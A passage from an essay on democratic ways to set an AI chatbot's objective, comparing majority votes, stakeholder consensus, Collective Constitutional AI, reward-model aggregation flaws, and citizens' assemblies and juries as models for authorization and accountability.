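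The vote also has to bind the company. A developer could promise beforehand to adopt the winner, publish the ballots so that outsiders could recount them, and let auditors test whether the released chatbot behaves as voters decided. The audit matters because a correct count doesn't guarantee that the reward model reproduces the result, or that the chatbot learns it.

If a developer did all this, the majority could hold it to account, but a persistent minority could not. The 45 people in groups Y and Z all prefer C to A. They could call a vote between the two every year and lose by ten votes each time. To change the result, they would have to persuade six people in group X to join them or gain a power to refuse, which majority rule doesn't give them.

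## Which tests a stakeholder consensus can pass

A stakeholder consensus lets a minority that would lose every majority vote refuse a result. In the 100-person example, everyone insists on at least 5 points, so behaviour C is the only one that all 100 people can accept. A majority vote binds the losers only because they agreed to the procedure beforehand, whereas a consensus requires everyone to agree to the result itself. If all 100 people really agreed to C, it is hard to think of a clearer case of authorization.

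### The contractualist case

Contractualists think that a rule is justified if the people it affects could all agree to it under fair conditions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to AI. They think each system should follow standards that suit its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system, and that developers should stop trying to satisfy people's combined preferences. For example, a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road even if most passengers wanted to go faster.

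They argue, in part, that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. Someone choosing between a job near her parents and a job she would love has to work out how much each consideration matters, and she may find that she can't compare them. Her preference comes from this reasoning rather than from a ranking she already had, and it may change with her circumstances. A record of her choice leaves out the reasons she would give if someone challenged it.

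They also think developers misread what annotators tell them. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers may be good evidence of what users would enjoy, but the same users might say no if asked whether the chatbot should do this, all things considered. Similarly, when an annotator picks the less harmful of two responses, her answer is evidence about the standard of harm she applied. If most annotators don't notice anti-Semitic tropes, a system that counts their judgements equally will learn to miss them too.

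In the copyright case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto. They expect negotiated standards to be practical as well as fair, because self-interested parties can agree to a rule that benefits them all without agreeing on a single scale for measuring everyone's benefits.

An agreement can be unanimous and still unfair. For example, if group Z had no other chatbot to use and would settle for 1 point, everyone would accept behaviour B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore require, at a minimum, that everyone gain compared with a fair starting position. They favour a stricter condition, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which developers must justify a standard to each stakeholder on grounds "that none can reasonably reject".

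Somebody has to judge what is reasonable, though. Each member of group Z could complain about B, and each member of group Y about C, because they would get 5 points less than under the other option. Most people would probably side with group Z, because its members would have only 1 point under B, while group Y's members would still have 5 under C. But the choice would depend on that judgement about fairness as much as on anyone's agreement.

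Stakeholders may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that where a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own. In the example, three separate chatbots would give each group its favourite behaviour and a combined total of 775 points, more than any single behaviour can. This doesn't work if the contested request is for help writing fake product reviews, because other people bear the consequences. For such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that people would hypothetically agree to, but this gives up consensus's advantage on authorization.

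### Who sits at the table

When group Z is absent, groups X and Y can both accept B, and both prefer it to C. A developer that chooses the participants can get unanimous agreement to any of the three behaviours:

| Groups present | Behaviours everyone present accepts | The one they all like best |
|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C | A |
| X and Y | B, C | B |
| X, Y and Z | C | C |

Inviting everyone is rarely possible. If each person independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that everyone accepts it is 37 percent with 100 people and less than 1 in 20,000 with 1,000 people. A few spokespeople therefore usually negotiate instead, and each one's agreement commits her group only if the group authorized her to give it.

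Suppose a company invites the director of a charity for blind people to negotiations. The charity's board hired her to run its services, and most blind people had no part in choosing her. Her advice may be excellent, but the company can't treat her signature as theirs. If blind people elected a spokesperson instead, they would presumably do so by majority vote, and some would be outvoted before the negotiations began. So even when no spokesperson is overruled, a consensus can rest on a series of majority votes that overruled some of the people represented.

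Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want "all relevant stakeholders" to take part, but a general-purpose chatbot affects almost everyone to some degree. If authors get a veto over copied stories, the real people described in those stories might reasonably ask for one too. Each additional veto protects someone but makes it more likely that every option will be blocked. The company behind the chatbot usually decides who gets a veto. It also sets the agenda, which may leave out questions of power and money, a complaint Farrell and Han make about public panels.

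### Vetoes and the status quo

A veto can make a company more accountable to group Z, because the company has to explain itself to the group to get its consent, which it could avoid if it needed only a majority. But a veto only blocks changes, so it doesn't help someone who needs a change because the existing objective serves them badly.

Suppose the company has already adopted one of the three behaviours, and people veto any change that would leave them worse off. If the chatbot starts with A, group X blocks both alternatives. If it starts with B, group Y blocks both. If it starts with C, group Y blocks A and group Z blocks B. The first behaviour stays in place in every case, so whoever chose it, usually the developer, has in effect made the decision.

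Delay has a similar effect. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the US replaced its method of allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the method took account of patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they could expect to gain. Critics questioned whether it was fair to old people and recognized urgent cases. Several rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and advocates led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Both patients and doctors praised it. The process took 20 years, during which the old rules presumably still applied to patients.

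The parties could agree that an objective expires after a year unless everyone renews it. The developer would then need their continuing consent, which is close to what accountability requires. But they would also have to agree on what happens if someone refuses to renew. If the chatbot shuts down, whoever would miss it least can demand the most from the others. People also have a reason to exaggerate the least they would accept, because nobody else can observe it. If group Y claimed to need 6 points when it needed only 5, it would block C, and no behaviour would be left.

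### What a consensus gives each person

C does well on acting for people in at least one respect. The developer can tell each of the 100 people that the chatbot gives them the minimum they asked for. That reason refers to each person's own interests, as Pitkin requires. A developer who used a welfare sum or a majority vote could not give group Z that reason.

With this protection, however, C provides 130 fewer points in total than B, and a member of group Y gets half of what she would get under B. If she gives up this much on every issue, she may decide that the chatbot represents people's objections but not their wishes. C also comes last on likeness. A consensus shows what people will tolerate, which may be very different from what they want.

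### Collective Constitutional AI

In the 2023 process described earlier, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI, tried something close to a consensus rule. Participants voted on statements using a modified version of Polis, an online platform that sorts people into opinion groups. Each statement's group-aware consensus score was the product of its levels of support in the two groups. Scores averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. Huang and colleagues concluded that participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave.

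The score protects a minority only if the software recognizes it as a group. Polis places people on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and then looks for clusters. Suppose the 100 people voted "agree" on every behaviour that gives them at least 5 points, and the software put groups X and Z together in one cluster and group Y in the other. The score for B would be:

GAC(B) = 55/70 × 30/30 = 0.79

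This score is above the project's cut-off of 0.723, so B would enter the constitution even though all 15 people in group Z voted against it. If group Z had formed its own cluster, B's score would have been zero.

The researchers also wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. They merged similar statements by hand so that an idea suggested by several people wouldn't count several times. They reworded the results as instructions beginning "Choose the response that", gave every included statement equal weight, and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Most of these decisions seem sensible, and Huang and colleagues are open about them, but the participants never approved the finished text.

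The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories.

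The public model did slightly worse than the standard model on likeness. Its answers to survey questions about politics were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. A constitution drawn from shared opinions seems to have produced a model that avoids subjects on which people disagree. The participants may have wanted this, but it makes the model's answers less like their own.

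Shared wording can also hide disagreement. One of the public principles is to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". Someone who wants a chatbot to present both sides of every dispute could vote for this, and so could someone who wants it to say which side has the better evidence. When a user asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political questions, the public model tended to stay neutral. Both are reasonable ways to apply the principle, but the participants hadn't voted on either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it, and suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour.

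In its launch post, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) said it was more excited about the process than the model, and hoped developers would build similar processes into their main models. Anthropic did so only to a small extent. In 2024, it added a principle from the experiment, encouraging respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The public did not vote on its January 2026 constitution. The experiment showed that developers can train a working model on publicly chosen principles, but it gave the public no lasting power over Anthropic's models.

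### Group statements written by a language model

Participants in that project did not discuss the statements with one another. In a 2024 study, Tessler and other colleagues had language models write a single statement for a whole group. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, who emphasized the role of communication in reaching agreement.

Members of a small group write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts. The members then rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to revise the statement, and the members choose between the original and the revision. The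 process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators. The groups were also less divided afterwards, which suggests that some people changed their minds rather than just accepting a vague text. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give minority views more weight than that. Tessler and colleagues add that the simulated election between drafts contributed most to the high endorsement.

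But that election does not require consensus. The study used the Schulze method, which picks the draft that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one. In a group of five, three people can therefore elect a statement that the other two would reject. An earlier version of the system could choose the statement that the most dissenting member liked best, which is closer to giving everyone a veto. Tessler and colleagues object that this approach compares the strength of different people's preferences and may reward people who exaggerate them.

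They think the system's main promise is that it could make deliberation fast enough for very large groups, provided its designers build fairness into each component and keep monitoring whether it works. Even then, endorsing a statement about the voting age wouldn't authorize anyone to act on it. A developer that wanted to use such statements as an AI objective would have to tell the participants and ask them to agree to that use too.

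### Why agreement may not survive training

Even if everyone agrees that one response is better than another, a reward model can learn to rank them the other way round, because the same parameters determine all of its scores. A model that could set each response's score independently wouldn't have this problem, because it would rank responses by their Borda scores, and a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda score.

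Suppose a reward model measures how much detail and how much warmth a response has, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results. Sixty percent of annotators like both features equally. The other 40 percent dislike both, and dislike detail four times as much as warmth. The annotators make three kinds of comparison:

| Difference between the responses | Comparisons | Annotators who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
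|---|---|---|---|
| The first has 1 more unit of detail | 1,000 | 60% | 59.5% |
| The first has 2 more units of warmth | 1,000 | 60% | 60.4% |
| The first has 1 less unit of detail and 1.5 more of warmth | 10 | 100% | 48.3% |

In the third comparison, the 60 percent gain more from the extra warmth than they lose from the missing detail. The 40 percent dislike the warmth, but they like having less detail even more. Everyone therefore prefers the first response, but the best-fitting weights, about 0.38 for detail and 0.21 for warmth, give it the lower score.

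With weights of 0.4 for both features, even this simple model would have put every pair in the order that most annotators prefer. But it would then have predicted that 69 percent prefer the warmer response in the second kind of comparison, when only 60 percent do. Across 1,000 comparisons, that error worsens the model's fit more than getting the other 10 right improves it.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear reward models like this one can reverse unanimous preferences. It also shows that any method that fits a linear model using only the majority's verdict on each pair will sometimes reverse them too. The paper offers a method that avoids the problem. It fills a ranking from the top, starting with the responses that win the most head-to-head votes, and places a response only if a linear model can rank it there without reversing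 any unanimous preference.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the problem can persist in more flexible reward models, namely small neural networks with one hidden layer and models that use polynomials of any fixed degree. Their explanation is that a model which has to reconcile disagreements can't separate every pair of responses as widely as would fit that pair best. Comparisons have more influence on the compromise when they are common or involve large differences between responses, and the warmth comparisons in the example meet both conditions.

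Their result may matter more for written constitutions than for ordinary annotation. Thousands of annotators are seldom unanimous, but two or three principles often favour the same response. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter and show that one response can be more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower score. Stakeholders could therefore agree on every principle in a constitution and still get a reward model that sometimes goes against all the principles at once.

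*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how often linear reward models reverse unanimous preferences, using data from the Habermas Machine study, in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements. A model trained in the standard way reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous preferences, and a method that penalizes reversals reduced this to 0.44 percent. The rate in commercial systems could be higher or lower, because the researchers kept the features fixed, whereas developers often train them along with the rest of the reward model.

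A developer may also be able to reduce the problem by choosing its comparisons carefully. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all possible differences between responses evenly and each difference is the same size. No real dataset is that regular, but a developer could get closer by collecting more comparisons of the rare kinds. It could also check how the reward model scores the pairs on which all annotators agreed, but it would then have to test the finished chatbot too.

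## Whether all the tests can be met together

A welfare sum, a majority vote and a stakeholder consensus each do well on some tests and badly on others. No rule could meet all the tests if some of them contradicted each other, and some political theorists think that likeness and accountability do.

### Likeness against accountability

Pitkin objects to the descriptive view because we can hold people to account for what they do, but not for what they are. Suppose a parliament reserves a seat for a tenant farmer, and the farmer who holds it votes to raise rents. The other tenants can complain about her vote, but she is still a tenant farmer, so on this view she represents them as well as she did before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, because of tensions like this one, the concept of representation may be internally incoherent.

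One person can still have both likeness and accountability. A tenant farmer, for example, can resemble her voters and also have to face them at the next election. But Philip Pettit gives a reason to think the election would spoil the likeness. If a typical member wants to be re-elected, she will start asking what voters and donors will reward and stop acting on the attitudes that made her typical. She may still do what voters want, but as their deputy rather than as their proxy.

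Annotators can face the same pressure. Suppose a company recruits a random sample of the public but renews contracts only for people who agree with its answers. Annotators who need the work will learn to guess what the company wants. They will then be accountable to the company, and their answers will no longer be good evidence about the public.

Pettit's mechanism is weaker where voters have picked someone who already wants what they want, as in Mansbridge's selection model. Evidence from parliaments also suggests that different kinds of representation can support each other. Schwindt-Bayer and Mishler studied the representation of women in 31 democracies and found that the electoral system strongly affected how closely legislatures resembled the population. Greater likeness made legislatures more responsive to women's policy concerns and made people see them as more legitimate. So elections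 don't remove all the benefits of likeness. But the study doesn't test Pettit's claim directly, because it doesn't compare members who want re-election with similar members who can't seek it.

### Young's process

Iris Marion Young describes representation as a process that moves between authorization and accountability, so any verdict on a representative is provisional. She rejects the idea that a representative either has or lacks the right relation to people at a given moment. Citizens discuss what they want before an election, then choose someone. The representative acts with that discussion in mind, knowing she will have to explain herself. Citizens judge her explanation, and their judgement shapes what they authorize next time.

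This helps with some apparent conflicts. A legislator may vote against her constituents' wishes in March and persuade them by June that she was right. Someone who checked only in March would say she had failed to represent them. On Young's view, representation depends on whether the disagreement led to an exchange that could have changed either side's mind.

It helps less with Pettit's problem, because a member who expects to explain herself will anticipate how her audience will react. Young can accept this, since she thinks one person could never be identical to many. But she then gives up likeness as a requirement instead of reconciling it with accountability.

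An objective that a developer trains once and never revisits doesn't take part in any such process, even if the annotators authorized it.

If no single body can pass every test, several bodies together might. Kuyper (2016), in *Systemic Representation*, argues that we should judge unelected representatives by their position in a wider democratic system. A randomly selected panel could then meet the likeness test, and a public vote could meet the authorization test. But each body might excuse its own failings by pointing to another.

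### The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly

British Columbia tried such a division in 2003 on the question of how to elect the province's politicians, where those already elected had an obvious conflict of interest. Under first-past-the-post, the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat. In 2001, this system left the opposition with two of the legislature's 79 seats, although it had won 42 percent of the vote. *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), by the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, describes what followed.

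The assembly's mandate was to compare ways of turning votes into seats and recommend whether to keep the existing one. The governing party had promised before the election that any proposal for change would go to a referendum, and the legislature approved the terms unanimously.

Organizers sent 23,034 letters, and 1,715 people, or about 7 percent, replied that they were interested. Of these, 964 attended selection meetings, where the organizers drew names from a hat, taking one man and one woman from each district. The 158 members chosen matched the province by gender and geography but included nobody from its First Nations. The government changed the terms so two Aboriginal members could join, which brought the assembly to 160 members and a chair.

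The members spent eleven months on the question. They attended six weekends of classes, held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. They voted 123 to 31 for the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates for several seats at once, over a mixed system. They then voted 142 to 11 against keeping first-past-the-post, and 146 to 7 to recommend the new system to the public.

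According to Elections BC (2005), the May 2005 referendum would bind the government only if at least 60 percent of voters said yes and the proposal won a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. It won a majority in 77 districts but only 57.69 percent of the total vote, so it fell short. Voters considered the proposal again in 2009, when it won 39.1 percent of the vote and majorities in 7 of 85 districts, according to the Political Database of the Americas' *Electoral Referendum*.

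The assembly recommended the new system with 95 percent of its votes, but fewer than 58 percent of voters in the referendum agreed. The 7 percent who answered the letter may have been keener on reform than their neighbours, or eleven months of study may have changed the members' minds. If study did change their minds, it made the panel better informed but less like the public on this subject. A defender of the panel could argue that it showed how the public would have voted with the same information. A critic could argue that the rest of the province hadn't taken the classes and shouldn't have to accept their results. The referendum settled the matter in the critic's favour by leaving the final decision to the public.

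The proposal failed under a rule that the legislature had chosen. It would have passed under simple majority rule, but the 60 percent threshold let 42 percent of voters keep the existing system and so broke May's condition of neutrality. There are good reasons to protect electoral rules from narrow majorities, but the politicians who approved this protection all held their seats under the old rules.

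The assembly was weakest on accountability, because it disbanded after submitting its report. This did the public little harm, since the assembly couldn't impose anything. It had also proposed that citizens take part in a review after three elections under the new system. The review would have given people a later chance to object, but only if voters had approved the new system first.

### Constituency juries

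A permanent panel could keep watch for longer. *Constituency Juries* (2025) proposes one for every elected member of parliament. About 50 randomly chosen constituents would serve for three months, and a third of them would leave after each monthly session. Service would be compulsory, because volunteers tend to be better educated and better off. The jurors would spend about a week studying their member's record, which she would then have to explain to them in public. If they weren't satisfied, they could censure her or trigger a recall election, in which all her constituents would decide whether to keep her.

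This arrangement gives Pettit's two roles to different people. The member wants to be re-elected, so she has a reason to respond to voters. The jurors can't stand for re-election, so they have no such reason to suppress their own reactions. They also don't write laws, which would take much longer to learn and would make them more attractive to lobbyists. A parliament of 500 members would have 25,000 jurors at any one time, which would make bribing or lobbying them expensive.

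*Constituency Juries* argues that jurors must be able both to question a member and to threaten her with punishment. If they could only punish, they might hold her to her promises even when circumstances had changed, and she could safely ignore them if they could only ask questions. In 2010, Britain's Liberal Democrats voted to nearly triple university tuition fees, six months after campaigning against any rise. Under this proposal, they could have told their juries that a coalition requires compromise, and the jurors would have decided whether that was good enough, by whatever standard they thought right.

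A jury of only 50 members will often differ from its constituency. If 55 percent of constituents support their member, a random jury will still contain a majority of opponents about one time in five. The proposal therefore requires a majority for recall at two sessions in a row. But two-thirds of the jurors would serve at both, so if everyone voted on prior loyalty, the second vote would reduce the chance of recall only to about one in ten. Requiring two-thirds of the jury to agree, even at a single session, would reduce it to about one in a thousand.

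Nobody can vote the jurors out, either, but they would have to publish their reasons for a recall, and the voters could overrule them by re-electing the member. That seems adequate, because the jury could only force a vote, and the voters would decide the result. It is less clear whether this would work in practice. Projects in Australia, Germany and the US have brought randomly chosen constituents together to advise their representatives, but none gave the constituents power to punish those representatives.

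### A combined arrangement for an AI objective

The same parts could be used to set an AI objective in five steps. A legislature gives a mandate, a randomly selected panel chooses a text, the panel publishes its reasons, the public ratifies or rejects the text, and everyone reconsiders it on a fixed date.

| Step | Test it mainly serves | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Authorization | It leaves out people abroad, or makes the company's existing objective the fallback |
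| Random panel | Likeness | Few people agree to serve, and those who do change as they learn |
| Published reasons | Acting for | The reasons are too vague to dispute, or don't address the losers |
| Binding ratification | Authorization | A majority approves a text that serves a minority badly |
| Scheduled revision | Accountability | The company controls the information, or the same people lose again |

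The mandate would state which systems the text governs, how large a majority it needs and what happens if voters reject it. These details should be fixed before anyone knows what the panel will recommend, because they can decide the result.

The panel could choose between drafts written by others instead of writing the text itself. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) suggests that elected legislators propose options and large random juries choose between them, so that partisans make the proposals and more dispassionate people decide. For an AI objective, the developer, its critics and groups of users could each submit a draft. This would give technical experts a role but not the final say. But if only the developer could submit drafts, the panel would be choosing among options the company already wanted.

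The panel also has to be fairly large. Suppose the 55/30/15 split in the 100-person example held for a whole country. A random panel of 20 would include nobody from group Z about 4 percent of the time, and its members might then never learn how little behaviour B does for that group. A random panel of 100 would almost never leave the group out.

Suppose the panel recommends C and explains why. Group Y, which would do better under B, might reply that the panel has underestimated how much Y's members need B. Giving reasons helps meet the test of acting for people only if that reply can reach someone able to change the text, so the panel should have time to revise the text before the vote.

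The result at ratification depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the vote fails. The chatbot might decline the contested requests, which we can suppose is worth 4 points to everybody. Or the company might have already adopted behaviour A, which would then stay in place.

| Proposal | Votes in favour if the chatbot otherwise declines | Votes in favour if A otherwise stays |
|---|---|---|
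| A | 55 | |
| B | 85 | 30 |
| C | 100 | 45 |

The panel's recommendation passes unanimously in one case and loses in the other, although the people and their preferences are the same. British Columbia's 60 percent threshold would also stop A from passing if the chatbot would otherwise decline, but it would not remove A once it was in place. So a company that releases its chatbot first and holds the vote later has a large advantage.

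Ratification would need time as well as legal force and audits. British Columbia took about two years to go from its terms of reference to its referendum, and developers replace their models faster than that. The public would therefore do better to ratify a written text that applies to successive models than to ratify a particular reward model.

Scheduled revision would supply the later stages of Young's process, since people could compare what the panel predicted with what the chatbot did before renewing their approval. Between revisions, something like a constituency jury could question the developer every month and call an early vote if the answers were bad. Members of the public could then hold the developer to account without each having to follow its work. But the questioning would achieve little if the developer decided which records the jury saw.

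### Which test should give way

Even this arrangement leaves some conflicts unresolved. The panel might favour C when most voters would rather keep A. The vote should probably take priority over likeness in that case, because there is less need to infer the public's wishes from a sample once the public has heard the panel's reasons and voted. The case for deferring to voters is weaker if turnout is low or if the company has misled them.

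Some theorists would give likeness a larger role. Shoemaker (2024), in *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People*, argues that elected representatives make ordinary citizens their political inferiors, and proposes representative panels as an alternative. This objection to electing people to stand in for others counts against letting a legislature write the mandate alone, but not against a referendum, in which citizens decide for themselves. The mandate could go to a popular vote too, but people would then have to vote on procedure before they had seen any results.

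A random panel with the final say would also have weaknesses. *Constituency Juries* warns that randomly chosen legislators might resist lobbying less well than elected ones, since voters couldn't remove them. A company with billions at stake in the wording of an objective would have a strong reason to lobby the panel.

It is harder to say what should happen when authorization conflicts with acting for people. If the chatbot would otherwise decline the contested requests, 85 people would vote for B, and the 15 in group Z would get 1 point each. Holding the vote every year wouldn't help them. When little is at stake, as with a chatbot's tone, the vote should probably stand. When an option would leave the losers without something they badly need, the mandate could rule it out before anyone votes, as a bill of rights limits what a majority may do. Acting for people would then take priority, but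 within limits that the public had authorized. A persistent minority would still depend on other people to write those limits, and those people might refuse.

### Which kinds of representation people accept

Even if theorists disagree about which test matters most, researchers can ask people whose decisions they would accept. Arnesen and Peters (2018) compared descriptive, formal and responsive representation, and found that people tend to be more willing to accept a political decision if the body that made it reflects society. This supports using a random panel, though this willingness may partly reflect a mental shortcut. Voters infer what candidates stand for from the candidates' social characteristics alone, so they may trust a panel that looks like them without knowing what its members think.

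Responsiveness also matters to whether people accept a decision. Esaiasson and his co-authors combined experiments with a case study of a real decision. They found that people rewarded politicians for responsiveness if they were convinced the politicians had paid attention to their wishes. Politicians won more acceptance by listening and explaining than by adapting the decision to majority opinion. However, people who disliked the decision found it hard to believe that the politicians had been responsive at all.

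These results support the panel's use of hearings and published reasons, which let people see that somebody listened. But if listening and explaining win more acceptance than changing the decision, a company could abuse the process by holding hearings, publishing a thoughtful reply and keeping the objective it wanted. That company would fail Pitkin's condition that people's wishes can make a difference, but it might still do well in a survey of how satisfied people felt.

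Even an honest developer has difficulty persuading losers. In the 100-person example, everyone who gets at least 5 points might accept B, for an acceptance rate of 85 percent. The developer most needs to justify itself to the other 15 people, who may be the least likely to believe its explanation. A study of acceptance should therefore report the losers' answers separately.

These studies asked about politicians and political bodies. People might care less about how a company decides on a chatbot's manners, or more about who decides when a chatbot may refuse to help them. A developer could test this by telling randomly assigned groups that the same objective came from its own staff, a randomly selected panel or a referendum, and telling some people in each group that the result went against them.

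High acceptance of a process would give the developer a practical reason to prefer it, because people are more likely to comply with decisions they accept and less likely to campaign against them. But a respondent who says she would accept a panel's decision hasn't given the panel any power, and she may not know what the alternatives were.

Popular support isn't enough to put a reform into effect, either. In 2006, the French presidential candidate Ségolène Royal suggested that randomly chosen citizens hold politicians to account. Polls found 59 percent of the public in favour and 34 percent against, but politicians of all parties attacked the idea, and she withdrew it within a week. A company whose users want a binding vote on its objective can refuse them just as easily, unless a law gives them one.
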